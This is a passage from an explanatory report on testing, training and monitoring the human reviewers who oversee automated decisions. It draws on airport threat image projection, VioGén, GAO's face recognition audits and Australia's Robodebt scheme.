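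An agency could build a moral test into its work sample. One file might include a bank statement with £12 left and a note about a child's medicine, neither of which affects whether the claim is fraudulent. Candidates would write down what they would do next and why. Two raters, working separately and without seeing candidates' names, would record whether each candidate noticed what a refusal would mean for the claimant, explained how to appeal, or looked for another payment the claimant could get.

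Raters should not reward candidates for paying the claim, since a candidate can notice the child's situation and still rightly refuse. Many moral questions have no agreed answer to test against, but raters can agree much more easily on whether a candidate mentioned the medicine.

Attitude scales avoid the problem of scoring, but candidates can easily fake their answers. Almost every candidate will agree that "every claimant deserves respect". Suppose that one candidate in five exaggerates enough to raise their score by one standard deviation, and that the exaggerators' real attitudes are no better or worse than anyone else's. If the agency chooses the top-scoring quarter of candidates, exaggerators will take about 43% of the places. In the JRC experiment, professionals' stated preferences for women or Italians did predict whom they chose, but these professionals had no job to gain by hiding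 their preferences.

A good response to the file with the child's medicine is harder to fake because candidates must first notice what matters in it. But once they know the agency tests for this, they will search every file for a sad detail. A test also can't show whether candidates will still notice harm when they are tired and the queue is long.

Good answers may also predict conduct poorly. Jordan reports a weak correlation, 0.32 to 0.39, between moral judgement and behaviour. At that strength, choosing the top-scoring half of candidates would improve average behaviour by only 0.25 to 0.31 standard deviations, even if the test measured judgement perfectly and everyone answered honestly. Faked answers and unreliable scoring would reduce the gain. Noticing harm may predict behaviour better or worse than judging it does.

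Screening also raises the question of which values to select for. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the people who choose a system and its goals from those who make the final decisions about individuals. In its simulation, the final decision-makers can substantially change the results even when they are allowed to override only a limited number of recommendations. For example, an employment service might want to give extra training to a disadvantaged group, while its caseworkers reserve places for whoever is most likely to find a job.

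An employer that hires only people who share its goals could screen out those who would have objected to a harmful rule. A reviewer who agrees with the employer about everything will also be slow to notice when the employer is wrong. Caseworkers who don't seem to share the goals may not know what they are, and telling them would be easier than replacing them.

A moral test is more useful for deciding what to teach than whom to reject. Langer and colleagues suggest that people who oversee hiring and credit systems may need training in ethical reasoning. An officer who overlooked the child's medicine may only need to see a few such cases, and it would be unfair to exclude them over one file. The agency has a stronger reason to reject a candidate who noticed the medicine and wrote that people like that always lie, because this is direct evidence of how they would treat a claimant.

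### Unfair exclusion, privacy and employment law

A test can exclude people for reasons unrelated to the job. If candidates have one minute for each file but officers normally have ten, the test partly measures reading speed. It will then disadvantage people with dyslexia, or people who learned the language as adults, even if they find as many errors as anyone else given enough time.

A screening test that disadvantages a protected group may be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate. EU equality law allows a neutral requirement that particularly disadvantages such a group only if the requirement is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971) against a company whose diploma requirement and aptitude tests excluded a disproportionate number of Black workers and had not been shown to predict job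 performance. An employer that has checked its test's validity is in a much stronger legal position. It should also compare pass rates between groups and, where they differ, find out which questions cause the difference.

EU employers must also make reasonable accommodation for disabled candidates, such as extra time or a screen reader. The agency can refuse an adjustment that would defeat the purpose of the test, but it should be able to show that the job couldn't include the same adjustment.

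Questions about disposition also raise privacy problems. The General Data Protection Regulation lets employers collect only the personal data they need, and it gives extra protection to data that reveals political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs. Agreeing or disagreeing with a statement such as "Most people on benefits could work if they tried" may reveal a candidate's politics. Asking for consent doesn't solve this, because someone who needs the job can't freely refuse. Recording how a candidate handled a work sample is usually less intrusive than recording their beliefs, and it is more relevant to the job.

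The agency also has to be careful in how it marks the test. If software scores candidates and rejects the lowest without human review, the agency may be making a solely automated decision that Article 22 of the regulation restricts. If an AI system ranks candidates, it may count as a high-risk recruitment system under the AI Act, and would eventually need competent reviewers of its own.

Existing employees often have more protection than applicants. In Germany, for example, an employer with a works council needs the council's agreement for staff questionnaires and general assessment criteria. An officer who fails a test after years of deciding claims may have done nothing to justify dismissal. The agency can keep the officer on other work, provide training on the errors they missed, and let them try again with new files. Since some candidates fail by chance, it should offer applicants a second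 attempt as well.

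## Checking reviewers' performance at work

A reviewer who passed a work sample in January may be doing poor work by June. Skills fade without practice, and an update to the model can change which outputs are wrong. Candidates also know during a test that someone is watching and that some files contain errors, so they look harder than they might on an ordinary day.

Performance can change even within a shift. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study of airport screeners, who look for weapons in X-ray images of bags. When their workload was high, they began to detect fewer prohibited items after ten minutes. However, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports that screeners in a laboratory kept up their performance for an hour, with or without breaks. In Buser's four-month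 field study, detection fell over a session only when screeners had many images to inspect per minute. A test taken under a light workload is therefore weak evidence of performance under a heavy one.

A deployer can check reviewers' work in several ways after it has assigned them.

| Check | How a benefits agency could do it | What it shows best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted cases | Mix files with known answers into an officer's ordinary work | Errors under normal conditions | Results build up slowly, and officers may recognise the files |
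| Second independent review | Have another officer decide a random sample of the same files | Consistency between officers | Both officers can make the same mistake |
| Audit of past decisions | Re-examine closed files in depth | Real errors, which the agency can then correct | The harm has already happened |
| Short awareness test | Interrupt a shift with a question or a simulated fault | Attention at that moment | An attentive officer can still judge badly |
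| Periodic requalification | Repeat the work sample with new files | An individual's skill | Officers know that it is a test |

TechDispatch distinguishes two forms of second review. In the sequential form, a colleague sees the original decision and confirms or challenges it. In the parallel form, both people decide without knowing the other's view. The parallel form is the better check on performance, because a reviewer who sees a colleague's decision may defer to it, just as she might defer to the model.

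For audits, TechDispatch recommends representative samples and closer scrutiny of high-risk or uncertain decisions. An agency that samples some decisions more heavily has to correct for this when it estimates its overall error rate. Suppose it made 9,000 routine decisions and 1,000 doubtful ones, audits 100 of each, and finds 2 errors among the routine decisions and 20 among the doubtful ones. The raw figure is 22 errors in 200 files, or 11%. Applying each group's error rate to all its decisions gives an estimated 180 routine errors and 200 doubtful ones, or about 3.8% of the 10,000 decisions.

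### False threats in airport luggage

Airports have planted cases in screeners' work for more than twenty years because real bombs and guns are extremely rare in luggage, and people are more likely to miss a target they seldom see. The idea is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace its principles to a 1964 discussion of radar monitoring and industrial inspection.

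Threat image projection adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a prohibited item, at a random position, to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Airports typically do this with 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button. According to *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005), a message then tells the screener whether the system had planted a threat. Another message appears if the screener fails to spot a planted threat within the time allowed.

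After a screener finds a planted threat, the software removes it and the screener inspects the real bag again. If the screener flags a bag in which the software planted nothing, staff search it by hand or test it for explosives. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose detection rate falls below a threshold, and many of them have to pass a recertification test before they resume work.

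The most detailed evidence comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). They analysed 1,199,838 planted threats that 728 screeners had seen over four years at a European airport. To measure reliability, they split each screener's results into two random halves and calculated how closely the halves agreed. They then used the Spearman–Brown formula to predict the reliability of a longer test:

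r₂ = k·r₁ / [1 + (k − 1)·r₁]

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test, and r₂ is that of a test k times as long. On average, a screener had to see 125 planted threats for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory training.

The reliability of screeners' scores fell over the four years while the average detection rate rose. When most screeners find nearly all the planted threats, their scores are too similar to show who is better. In the last six months, each screener would have needed to see 324 planted threats for the scores to reach a reliability of 0.8, and 82% had seen fewer. The detection rate may have risen because screeners became more skilled or because they learned to recognise the images.

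Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners caught 79% of these items. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher on planted threats had about 1.5 times the odds of catching a real item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. Scores on planted threats therefore help predict how well screeners detect real items. But planted threats are easier to find, so a screener who detects 90% of them will probably detect a smaller share of real items.

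This supports using threat image projection to measure detection. It doesn't show how much planting threats improves detection, because no comparison group worked without them. The airport also had no usable figures for false alarms, so a high score could come from recognising threats well or from pressing the button readily.

### Planting files about people

TechDispatch presents threat image projection as a way to keep people attentive while overseeing automated decisions. *Human review*, the audit toolkit from the UK regulator, the ICO, similarly suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful.

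Planting errors makes most sense when a system is usually right and its reviewers have grown used to accepting its outputs. In the benefits example, where 73% of flags are wrong, officers already see plenty of errors. Planted errors could still give them useful feedback, since they rarely find out whether an honest claimant was refused.

A test with a planted gun has a clear correct answer, but officers can reasonably disagree about whether a late form deserves an exception. The agency should score planted files only if experienced people have independently reached the same answer. This makes the test fairer but leaves out some of the hardest decisions, so officers may do better on planted files than on real ones.

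The agency also shouldn't copy the practice of altering the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener can look at the bag again within seconds, but wrongly flagging a real claimant could delay her money or stay in her records. Inventing the whole file is safer. Some airports do something similar for checked luggage, using complete images of bags that staff can inspect for realism beforehand. They can also plant images of harmless bags to detect false alarms.

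An invented file used to test an officer can have real consequences. If she refuses the claim, she might trigger a letter to someone who happens to live at the invented address, or refer the case to a fraud investigator. If she approves it, the agency might pay money into a stranger's account. Her decision could also enter the data the agency uses to grade or retrain its model, as officers' decisions do at the Department for Work and Pensions.

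The software should therefore block every outgoing action on a planted file and keep the result out of the agency's statistics. If the officer phones the claimant, the call should reach the testing team, which can record that she made the enquiry. But if the software mistakes a real file for a planted one, it will block a real payment, so someone should check every day that the files it blocked are exactly the ones the agency planted.

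### How many planted cases are enough?

Suppose an officer catches 14 of 20 planted errors. Her score is 70%, but luck may have raised or lowered it considerably. A simple way to calculate the uncertainty is to add two imaginary catches and two imaginary misses, which gives 16 out of 24, or p = 0.667. The standard error is √[p(1 − p)/24] = 0.096. Going 1.96 standard errors in either direction gives a 95% interval of about 48% to 86%, so she could be missing anywhere from about one in seven errors to about half of them.

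If she catches 140 of 200, the interval narrows to about 63% to 76%. The score is the same, but ten times as many cases make the interval about a third as wide.

An officer who reviews 40 cases a day, 1% of them planted, sees a planted case every two and a half days. She needs 50 working days to see 20 of them and 500, or more than two years, to see 200. The agency may well have updated the model by then. Planting 5% would cut the time needed to see 200 to 100 days, but would take up two of her 40 cases each day. If half the planted cases contained correct outputs, to reveal whether she wrongly rejects them, she would need twice as long to see 200 errors.

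Twenty cases are too few to justify penalising anyone. If the agency retrained every officer who caught fewer than 12, about two in a team of 20 would fail by bad luck, even if all of them caught 70% of errors in the long run. The agency should therefore give low scorers a longer test.

Pooling results across the team is much faster. Twenty officers together see eight planted cases a day and reach 200 in 25 working days. The agency could find out within weeks whether the team catches fewer errors after a model update. But a team average of 70% could mean that everyone catches 70%, or that half the officers catch 90% and the rest 50%. The agency also needs many different files. If all 20 officers judge the same ten files, a single unusually hard one lowers 20 results at once, and an interval calculated as if the 200 results were independent makes the average look more certain than it is.

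Team results can also improve the estimate for an individual. Suppose officers' true detection rates average 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If each officer is scored on 20 cases, luck adds about as much variation to the scores as the real differences do, so the scores have a reliability of about 0.5. The best estimate for an officer who caught 10 of 20 is then about halfway between her own 50% and the team's 70%, or 60%.

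Requalification is the quickest way to test one person thoroughly. An officer who does nothing else can judge 200 test files in five working days instead of 500 working days. She will know that she is being tested, so the result shows her best performance. The agency also needs planted cases, which show how the team usually performs.

Requalification makes sense after a long absence, after a substantial update to the model, or when an officer's results on planted cases are worrying. Langer and colleagues mention system updates and changes of personnel as possible occasions for testing, but leave open how often to test. TechDispatch describes a proposal for term limits or rotation in oversight roles to keep people impartial, but moving skilled reviewers elsewhere would waste their experience.

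### Why 95% agreement proves little

A deployer can often calculate the agreement rate from logs without planting test cases, but the rate alone can't distinguish good review from bad, as the Spanish police system VioGén shows.

VioGén estimates the risk that a man will attack his current or former partner again. When a woman makes a complaint, an officer answers a questionnaire with 35 risk indicators, and the software assigns one of five levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The level determines how much protection the police give her. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reports in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers can raise the level but can't lower it, and that they leave it unchanged in 95% of cases. Eticas concludes that officers are relying on the system instead of their own judgement.

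Eticas took the 95% figure from a 2014 publication and had no access to the system's data. *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, says that officials later gave a similar figure and said police learn to overrule the score when the evidence calls for it. Both figures describe the earlier version of VioGén. Spain has replaced it with VioGén-2 under the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción nº 1/2025 de la SES* (2025).

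How often an officer agrees with the system is weak evidence of how well he reviews its scores. If 50 of 1,000 scores are too low, a perfect officer raises exactly those 50 and agrees with the system 95% of the time. An officer who raises 50 scores at random has the same agreement rate, but on average corrects only two or three of the 50 errors.

If e is the share of wrong outputs, and H and F are again the shares of wrong and right outputs that a reviewer rejects, then:

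agreement rate = 1 − [e × H + (1 − e) × F]

Many combinations of e, H and F give the same agreement rate. The rate becomes more informative if the deployer learns e from another source, such as an audit. For example, if 20% of the scores were too low, officers who changed only 5% of all scores could have corrected at most a quarter of the errors.

The women's later outcomes don't show VioGén's error rate either. The Star reports that about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk said they had been harmed again. But a low risk isn't zero, so further harm doesn't prove that a particular score was wrong. Police protection also affects whether a woman is harmed again.

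The killings are just as hard to interpret. In a judicial review of 98 of them, VioGén had rated 55 of the women (56%) at negligible or low risk. By comparison, Eticas' figures put between 87% and 94% of active cases at those two levels from 2015 to 2021. The scores therefore seem to be informative, even though most of these women were at the levels with the least protection. To judge whether officers should have raised the 55 scores, someone would have to establish from the files what the officers knew at the time.

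The 95% agreement rate may also include cases where officers thought a score was too high but had to leave it alone because they aren't allowed to lower scores.

Changes in the agreement rate are more useful than its level. Eticas cites a report that officers relied more on the scores when the pandemic increased their workload. If agreement rises while the system and the mix of cases stay the same, the deployer should look for a reason. It should also ask why an officer accepts 99% of outputs when colleagues with similar cases accept 80%, though that officer may be the one who is right.

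### When no right answer exists

Some decisions have no agreed correct answer to check reviewers against. Two competent recruiters may disagree about who deserves an interview, and Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions and that a system can't satisfy them all at once. A deployer can still measure whether its reviewers are consistent.

An organization can start by giving the same files to two reviewers separately. Suppose each recruiter accepts 90% of a tool's recommendations. Even if they chose at random at that rate, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 85%, they have achieved only 17% of the possible improvement over chance, (85 − 82) / (100 − 82). Statisticians call this measure Cohen's kappa. A low value means the result depends heavily on who reviews the file.

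A high value doesn't show that the decisions are good, because recruiters can share a prejudice. To check for this, the deployer can plant pairs of applications that differ only in a detail that shouldn't matter, such as whether the name suggests a man or a woman. It should give the two versions to different recruiters, chosen at random, and compare the results over many pairs, because two recruiters may disagree about any one pair for other reasons.

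The deployer can also check whether reviewers opened the evidence and considered the applicant's explanation before deciding, and whether the reason they gave fits the file. A reviewer who never opened the evidence hasn't reviewed it, though one who does all of this can still reach a poor decision.

### How reviewers may game the measure

Even honest reviewers can learn which files are tests. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes planted items that seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or bombs that float at an angle above a flat laptop. Screeners at one airport found about a third of the planted images unrealistic. An invented claimant may be just as conspicuous if she has no payment history or doesn't appear in any other database. Officers who recognise her as a test will take more care than usual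 and may warn colleagues about her file.

The agency can make planted files harder to recognise by basing them on real, anonymised cases and retiring each one after a few uses. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, staff replaced at least 10% of the images each year, which may have been too few to stop screeners from becoming familiar with them.

Reviewers can find a shortcut to any simple target. If only missed errors count, they can improve their results by rejecting more outputs, which is another reason to score discernment. A minimum number of overrides encourages them to change outputs where it makes little difference. If managers measure how long a file stays open, reviewers can leave it on the screen while they do something else. Tying pay to any of these measures makes the shortcuts more attractive, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores on planted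 threats.

Independent checks, like the covert tests used at airports, can reveal gaming. If an officer catches 95% of planted errors but an audit finds many mistakes in her real decisions, she has probably learned to recognise the tests, or the tests are too easy. The deployer may also prefer easy tests if it has to show the results to a regulator.

### Testing compliance with oversight rules

Langer and colleagues consider how an organisation could show that its oversight satisfies Article 14 of the AI Act. Their workshop paper sets out options and problems but doesn't report a trial of any method. They suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by adding a test when the result of a checklist isn't clear enough. Reviewers in the test would oversee the system for a set period while testers recorded whether the reviewers noticed bad outputs, intervened when necessary and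 overrode the system correctly. Testers could also compare different ways of organising the review.

The table takes three checklist items from their paper and adds a possible test for each.

| Checklist item | Possible empirical test |
|---|---|
| The reviewer knows about the tendency to trust AI outputs too much | Record how often the reviewer drops a correct first answer after seeing a wrong output |
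| The reviewer has had adequate training on the system's capacities and limitations | Plant errors typical of this system, along with correct outputs |
| A stop button exists | Run an unannounced drill in a test environment and time the response |

If reviewers are tested only when the checklist is unclear, a deployer with complete paperwork would avoid the test even if its reviewers accepted everything. It would be safer to test whenever a checklist item claims that someone has an ability, and to inspect some deployers at random regardless of their paperwork.

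Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that organisations could justify it afterwards as the best possible one. A deployer can guard against this by writing down the pass mark, the number of cases and the types of error before the test begins. It should also record how it will treat cases without an agreed answer, so that it can't later drop the ones its reviewers got wrong.

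Small firms would find such tests particularly difficult. Two reviewers who each handle 40 cases a day, 1% of them planted, would together need 250 working days to see 200 planted cases. The system's provider could prepare one set of test files for all its customers, which would spread the cost and make the results easier to compare. Each firm would still have to add some of its own files, because a system that works well on one firm's applicants may misjudge another's.

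## The practical difficulties of running a programme

Large organisations have trouble with training too. Federal law enforcement agencies in the United States let staff use face recognition to search for suspects for years before most of the agencies required any training in it.

### Reviewers who start before they are trained

Staff who use face recognition software have to judge whether any of its proposed matches shows the right person, as did the passport officers whom White and colleagues tested. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined seven agencies that used commercial or non-profit face recognition services. According to GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology*, all seven started without requiring staff to take training in the technology. Between October 2019 and March 2022, six of them made about 63,000 searches, about 60,000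 of them without a training requirement in place. The seventh, Customs and Border Protection, thought training unnecessary partly because its staff rarely used face recognition, but it couldn't know how often they used it because it didn't count their searches.

Requiring training did not ensure that everyone completed it before using the services. From March 2021, Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) required a course of about three and a half hours before anyone used Clearview AI, one of the services, and it added a one-hour course in July. GAO compared training records with searches over the following year and found that 15 of 106 users had searched before completing the training. Those 15 made 569 of the 2,689 searches (21%), an average of 38 each, compared with 23 for trained users, although one or two very active people could account for the difference.

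HSI checked for training only once, when an official had to see proof of it before giving someone access. HSI officials told GAO that they knew of no untrained users. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had even less control because it only recommended a 24-hour course, and only to some staff. Of the 196 FBI employees who had used Clearview AI, 10 had completed training. At three other agencies, headquarters didn't know that staff were using free trial accounts, so it couldn't train them.

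In February 2023 the US Marshals Service made training compulsory, with an annual refresher, and it also had Clearview AI suspend the accounts of staff who didn't need them. Active accounts fell from 103 to three. All three users completed the training, and colleagues who want a search now have to ask one of them.

Other agencies followed. GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), a web page that GAO updates as agencies respond, reports that the FBI adopted a training requirement in December 2023. In June 2024, HSI introduced a process that gives accounts only to trained staff and rechecks them every year. Customs and Border Protection stopped using its two services and created a compulsory course for staff who plan to use another. Three of GAO's ten recommendations, all three about privacy, were still open when last updated, in June 2025 and January 2026.

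GAO measured course completion but did not measure whether trained staff misidentified fewer people. Even full attendance might have made little difference to accuracy, since the half-day face comparison course that Towler and colleagues evaluated had no measurable effect. A deployer could make the access rule more useful by requiring reviewers to pass a work-sample test, rather than attend a course, before they can log in.

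### Time for careful review

Training teaches reviewers to spend longer on each case, and the deployer has to pay for the extra time. In the benefits example, reviewing the 670 flags takes about 56 hours at five minutes each and 335 hours at thirty minutes each. (All the workload and cost figures here are illustrative.) If that many flags arrive every week and officers work 37.5 hours a week, the agency needs two officers at five minutes per flag and nine at thirty.

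Suppose the agency teaches its officers to phone claimants and check employers' records, but hires only enough staff to spend five minutes on each file. In 56 hours, officers who make these checks will finish about 112 files. The other 558 claimants, about 408 of them honest, will still be waiting. A manager who sees this queue will probably tell the officers to hurry, and they will go back to spending five minutes on each file.

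Rushed review also leaves a misleading record, because a refusal looks the same whether the review took five minutes or thirty. In January 2017, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency had four days instead of four weeks to review progress on the online system used in Robodebt, the welfare debt scheme. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) quotes the agency's warning that nobody should portray its involvement as an endorsement. An officer who reviews individual claims can rarely attach such a warning to a decision.

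An agency that doesn't have the staff to spend thirty minutes on every file could let officers approve a claim after a quick look but require a full review before they refuse one. If officers clear 250 claimants after a quick look and fully review the other 420, the total review time falls from 335 hours to about 266. Some fraudulent claims would get through, so the agency should audit a sample of the quick approvals. It could also raise the score at which the model flags a claim, which would leave fewer files to review but miss more fraud.

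### What the training itself costs

Training costs continue after the first course because reviewers leave and systems change. An agency with 300 reviewers that replaces 30% of them each year would have to train 90 new reviewers annually. If its system needs three updates a year, it would also have to train reviewers on those changes.

| Illustrative cost | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| First course for all reviewers | 300 × 20 hours | 6,000 |
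| Course for each year's newcomers | 90 × 20 hours | 1,800 |
| Refreshers after three updates | 300 × 3 × 4 hours | 3,600 |
| Total for each later year | 1,800 + 3,600 | 5,400 |

An agency that budgets for training as a one-off project will run out of money in the second year. Refreshers cost twice as much as training newcomers, so the agency has good reason to ask its supplier for fewer updates, or for a clear explanation of what each update changes.

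The course's 5,400 hours are only about 1% of the time that 300 people work in a year, at 1,600 hours each. Increasing the time per file from five minutes to thirty, by contrast, multiplies the hours of review by six. The course therefore takes far less time than the careful work it teaches, even after adding the time that trainers spend teaching and preparing practice files. This may tempt a deployer to pay for the course but not for the extra review time.

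The agency could spend less time on refreshers by giving reviewers a one-hour test after each update and requiring the four-hour session only for those who fail. If half pass, the tests and sessions together would take 2,700 hours a year instead of 3,600. But a one-hour test contains few files, so some reviewers will pass by luck.

Having fewer reviewers saves more time. A four-hour course for all 103 Marshals Service users would have taken 412 hours, while training three takes 12. Specialists also get more practice. But three people may have to look at faces for much of the day, and the service loses a third of its reviewing capacity when one of them leaves.

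### Targets and authority in Robodebt

Some of the staff who handled debts under Australia's Robodebt scheme knew what was wrong with the debts but couldn't stop them. The government began the scheme in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare going back to 2010. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", which was inaccurate and didn't comply with social security law.

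The law assessed income from work fortnight by fortnight, while the scheme took a person's annual pay from tax records and spread it evenly. Suppose a casual worker earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her $13,000 averages $500 over the year's 26 fortnights, so she would seem to have hidden $6,500 during the 13 fortnights in which she truthfully declared no income. The Canberra Times reports that recipients then had to prove they didn't owe the money, which could require old records they no longer had.

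Officials had pointed out the problem before the scheme began. According to Macdonald's summary of the Royal Commission's findings, in November 2014 an acting director at the Department of Social Services called the method flawed because the law required fortnightly assessment. In January 2015, a manager there said using the data this way would require changing the law.

Staff who worked on individual cases found the same fault. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at the Department of Human Services, told her supervisor and an internal help desk in writing that staff had to ignore evidence that no debt existed. "We are being asked to commit a fraudulent act," she wrote. A year later she emailed the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell. Taylor retired in mid-2017 with her warnings unheeded.

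Jeannie-Marie Blake, another compliance officer, told the Royal Commission that staff had instructions to get the job done with "no care on accuracy, no care on correctness". Neilson (2026) reports in *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* that Blake is now suing the Commonwealth over how it treated her. She alleges that when she objected in 2016, her team leader told her to carry on, ask for a transfer or find a job outside the public service. The Commonwealth denies receiving her concerns about whether the scheme was lawful.

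A third employee raised concerns after helping distressed customers. According to InDaily (2023), the department formally cautioned her and stopped her from serving customers with debt-related issues. This took her off the cases where she could have noticed more wrong debts.

Karen Harfield, a general manager responsible for compliance, told the inquiry that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the government's budget targets required more interventions (The New Daily, 2022). An officer who rejected a wrong debt was working against those targets.

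Taylor had both technical and moral awareness, since she knew how the calculation went wrong and what it did to people. But she lacked the authority to act, which Sterz and colleagues call causal power, and no course could have given her that. People who testify at an inquiry aren't typical of all staff, and many of their colleagues may not have noticed the fault. Johnson (2023) describes anonymous submissions from frontline workers who said they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal. These are weaker evidence than Taylor's messages, because the workers wrote them after the scheme collapsed, while she wrote hers as it was expanding.

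The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, more than three years after Taylor's first warnings, and later reduced to zero all debts that relied on averaging. In September 2024, The New Daily (2024) reported that an official investigation had found Campbell committed 12 breaches of the public service's code of conduct, including failing to respond sufficiently to whistleblowers and creating a culture that prevented scrutiny of the scheme.

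The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which concern frontline staff. It recommended consulting them when designing and introducing a programme, having managers review and respond to their feedback, and sending senior executives to work on the front line for a time. It also suggested exploring an internal college for training staff. But it doubted that better procedures would be enough. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023), the commissioner thought that preventing another Robodebt would depend on the government of the day, because culture is "set from the top down".

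A deployer can rely less on well-meaning managers. It could let a reviewer's override stand unless a manager reverses it in writing, with reasons. When several reviewers report the same fault, the complaint could go automatically to someone outside their chain of command with the power to pause that type of case until an expert has checked it. In Robodebt, this person would have needed to read only a few files to see that averaging credited people with income they had not earned.

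Some deployers might prefer to cap overrides so that reviewers across many offices follow the same policy. Tschiatschek and colleagues point out that when reviewers can change anything, the people who choose the system have no control over the results. But a cap does not depend on how many outputs are wrong. If the benefits agency allowed officers to override 10% of flags, they could release at most 67 of the 490 wrongly flagged claimants, however well trained they were. Checking a sample of overrides afterwards would protect the policy without forcing officers to confirm flags they know are wrong.

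### How quickly training fades

Johannes Walter, an economist at the German research institute ZEW, told Andrews for *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that training decision-makers isn't always foolproof. He gave the example of judges, who have plenty of legal training, and said little research exists on how to improve their judgement of AI advice. There is even less on how long any improvement lasts.

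Research on fraudulent emails offers a rough guide to how long the effects of training last, because employees have to reject fraudulent emails and accept genuine ones, much as reviewers have to reject bad outputs and accept good ones. Reinheimer and colleagues (2020) studied 409 employees at a German public body. After training, the employees were better at telling the two kinds of email apart. They were still better after four months, but after six months their performance was no longer significantly better than before the training. Reminders that used videos or interactive examples worked best, and their effect lasted at least another six months.

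If reviewers forget at a similar rate, they need a refresher about twice a year even when the system stays the same. Using what they learned every day might slow the forgetting, but only if they find out when they were wrong, which benefits officers seldom do.

### Losing the skill to check

Working with a system may also weaken the skills that people need to check it. Much of the debate about this concerns colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths that could become cancer. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported results for 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to mark suspicious areas on the screen. In the three months before its introduction, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage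 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors may have come to rely on the AI to direct their attention. But the researchers didn't randomise the study, and the patients examined without AI in the second period may have been different from the earlier ones. Critics also noted that the total number of examinations, with and without AI, had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired. Even with the AI's help, they found growths in only 25.3% of examinations, less than they had found unaided before. Either their skills had declined so much that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else had changed as well.

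New reviewers face a different risk, that of never acquiring the skill. In January 2026, Shen and Tamkin published a randomised experiment for the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software developers, most of them junior, learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on average in a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write the code. But participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may already have been better learners. The quiz also followed soon after the task, so the experiment can't show what happens over months of work.

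Neither study tested people who review decisions about individuals, and neither proves that reviewers' skills will decline. But a deployer can guard against the possibility with little extra work. A benefits officer who handles 40 files a day could decide four of them, including some the model had not flagged, before learning which ones it had. The agency could test her unaided accuracy each year on files with known answers, and give her more unaided practice if it falls.

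### Reviewers who work for someone else

A deployer may pay another company to supply its reviewers. Suppose the contractor gets £4 per file and pays reviewers £20 an hour. A five-minute review costs it £1.67 in wages and leaves £2.33, while a thirty-minute review costs £10 and loses £6. Even if the contractor sends every reviewer on the deployer's course, it may need them to ignore most of what they learned there to make a profit.

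Economists call it a principal–agent problem when someone acts on another's behalf but has different interests and information. Tschiatschek and colleagues see this problem between the people who choose a system and the reviewers who work with it. Outsourcing the review adds another employer, the contractor, between them. The contractor's staff may also lack access to the records needed to spot a wrong output.

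An organisation can rely on outside reviewers with whom it has no contract. After the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives stopped using face recognition services directly, its officials told GAO that it often worked with state and local police who might still use them. A match in a joint investigation could therefore come from someone whose training the bureau had never checked.

A deployer that outsources review should pay for the reviewers' time rather than for each file they review, and give them the same records, tests and planted cases as its own staff. It should also let the contractor's reviewers report faults directly to the deployer, because a contractor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to soften their complaints. Under the AI Act, the deployer will have the duty to assign competent reviewers, whoever employs them.

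### Vendors who don't share error data

Reviewers can't learn how often a system is wrong if the deployer can't find out. The vendor may treat the system's error rates as a trade secret, or may have measured them only on its own test data. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at Université Grenoble Alpes, told Andrews that training reviewers will be difficult when people can't understand how a system reaches its decisions.

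Sometimes the vendor has no data because no customer has asked for it. Marinus Analytics, one of the services in GAO's report, didn't count the FBI's face recognition searches, and neither did the FBI, though the company said it could start counting if a client wanted it to. An agency that doesn't know how many searches it made can't work out what share pointed to the wrong person. Deployers should ask for error data before they sign a contract, when the vendor has most to gain from agreeing.

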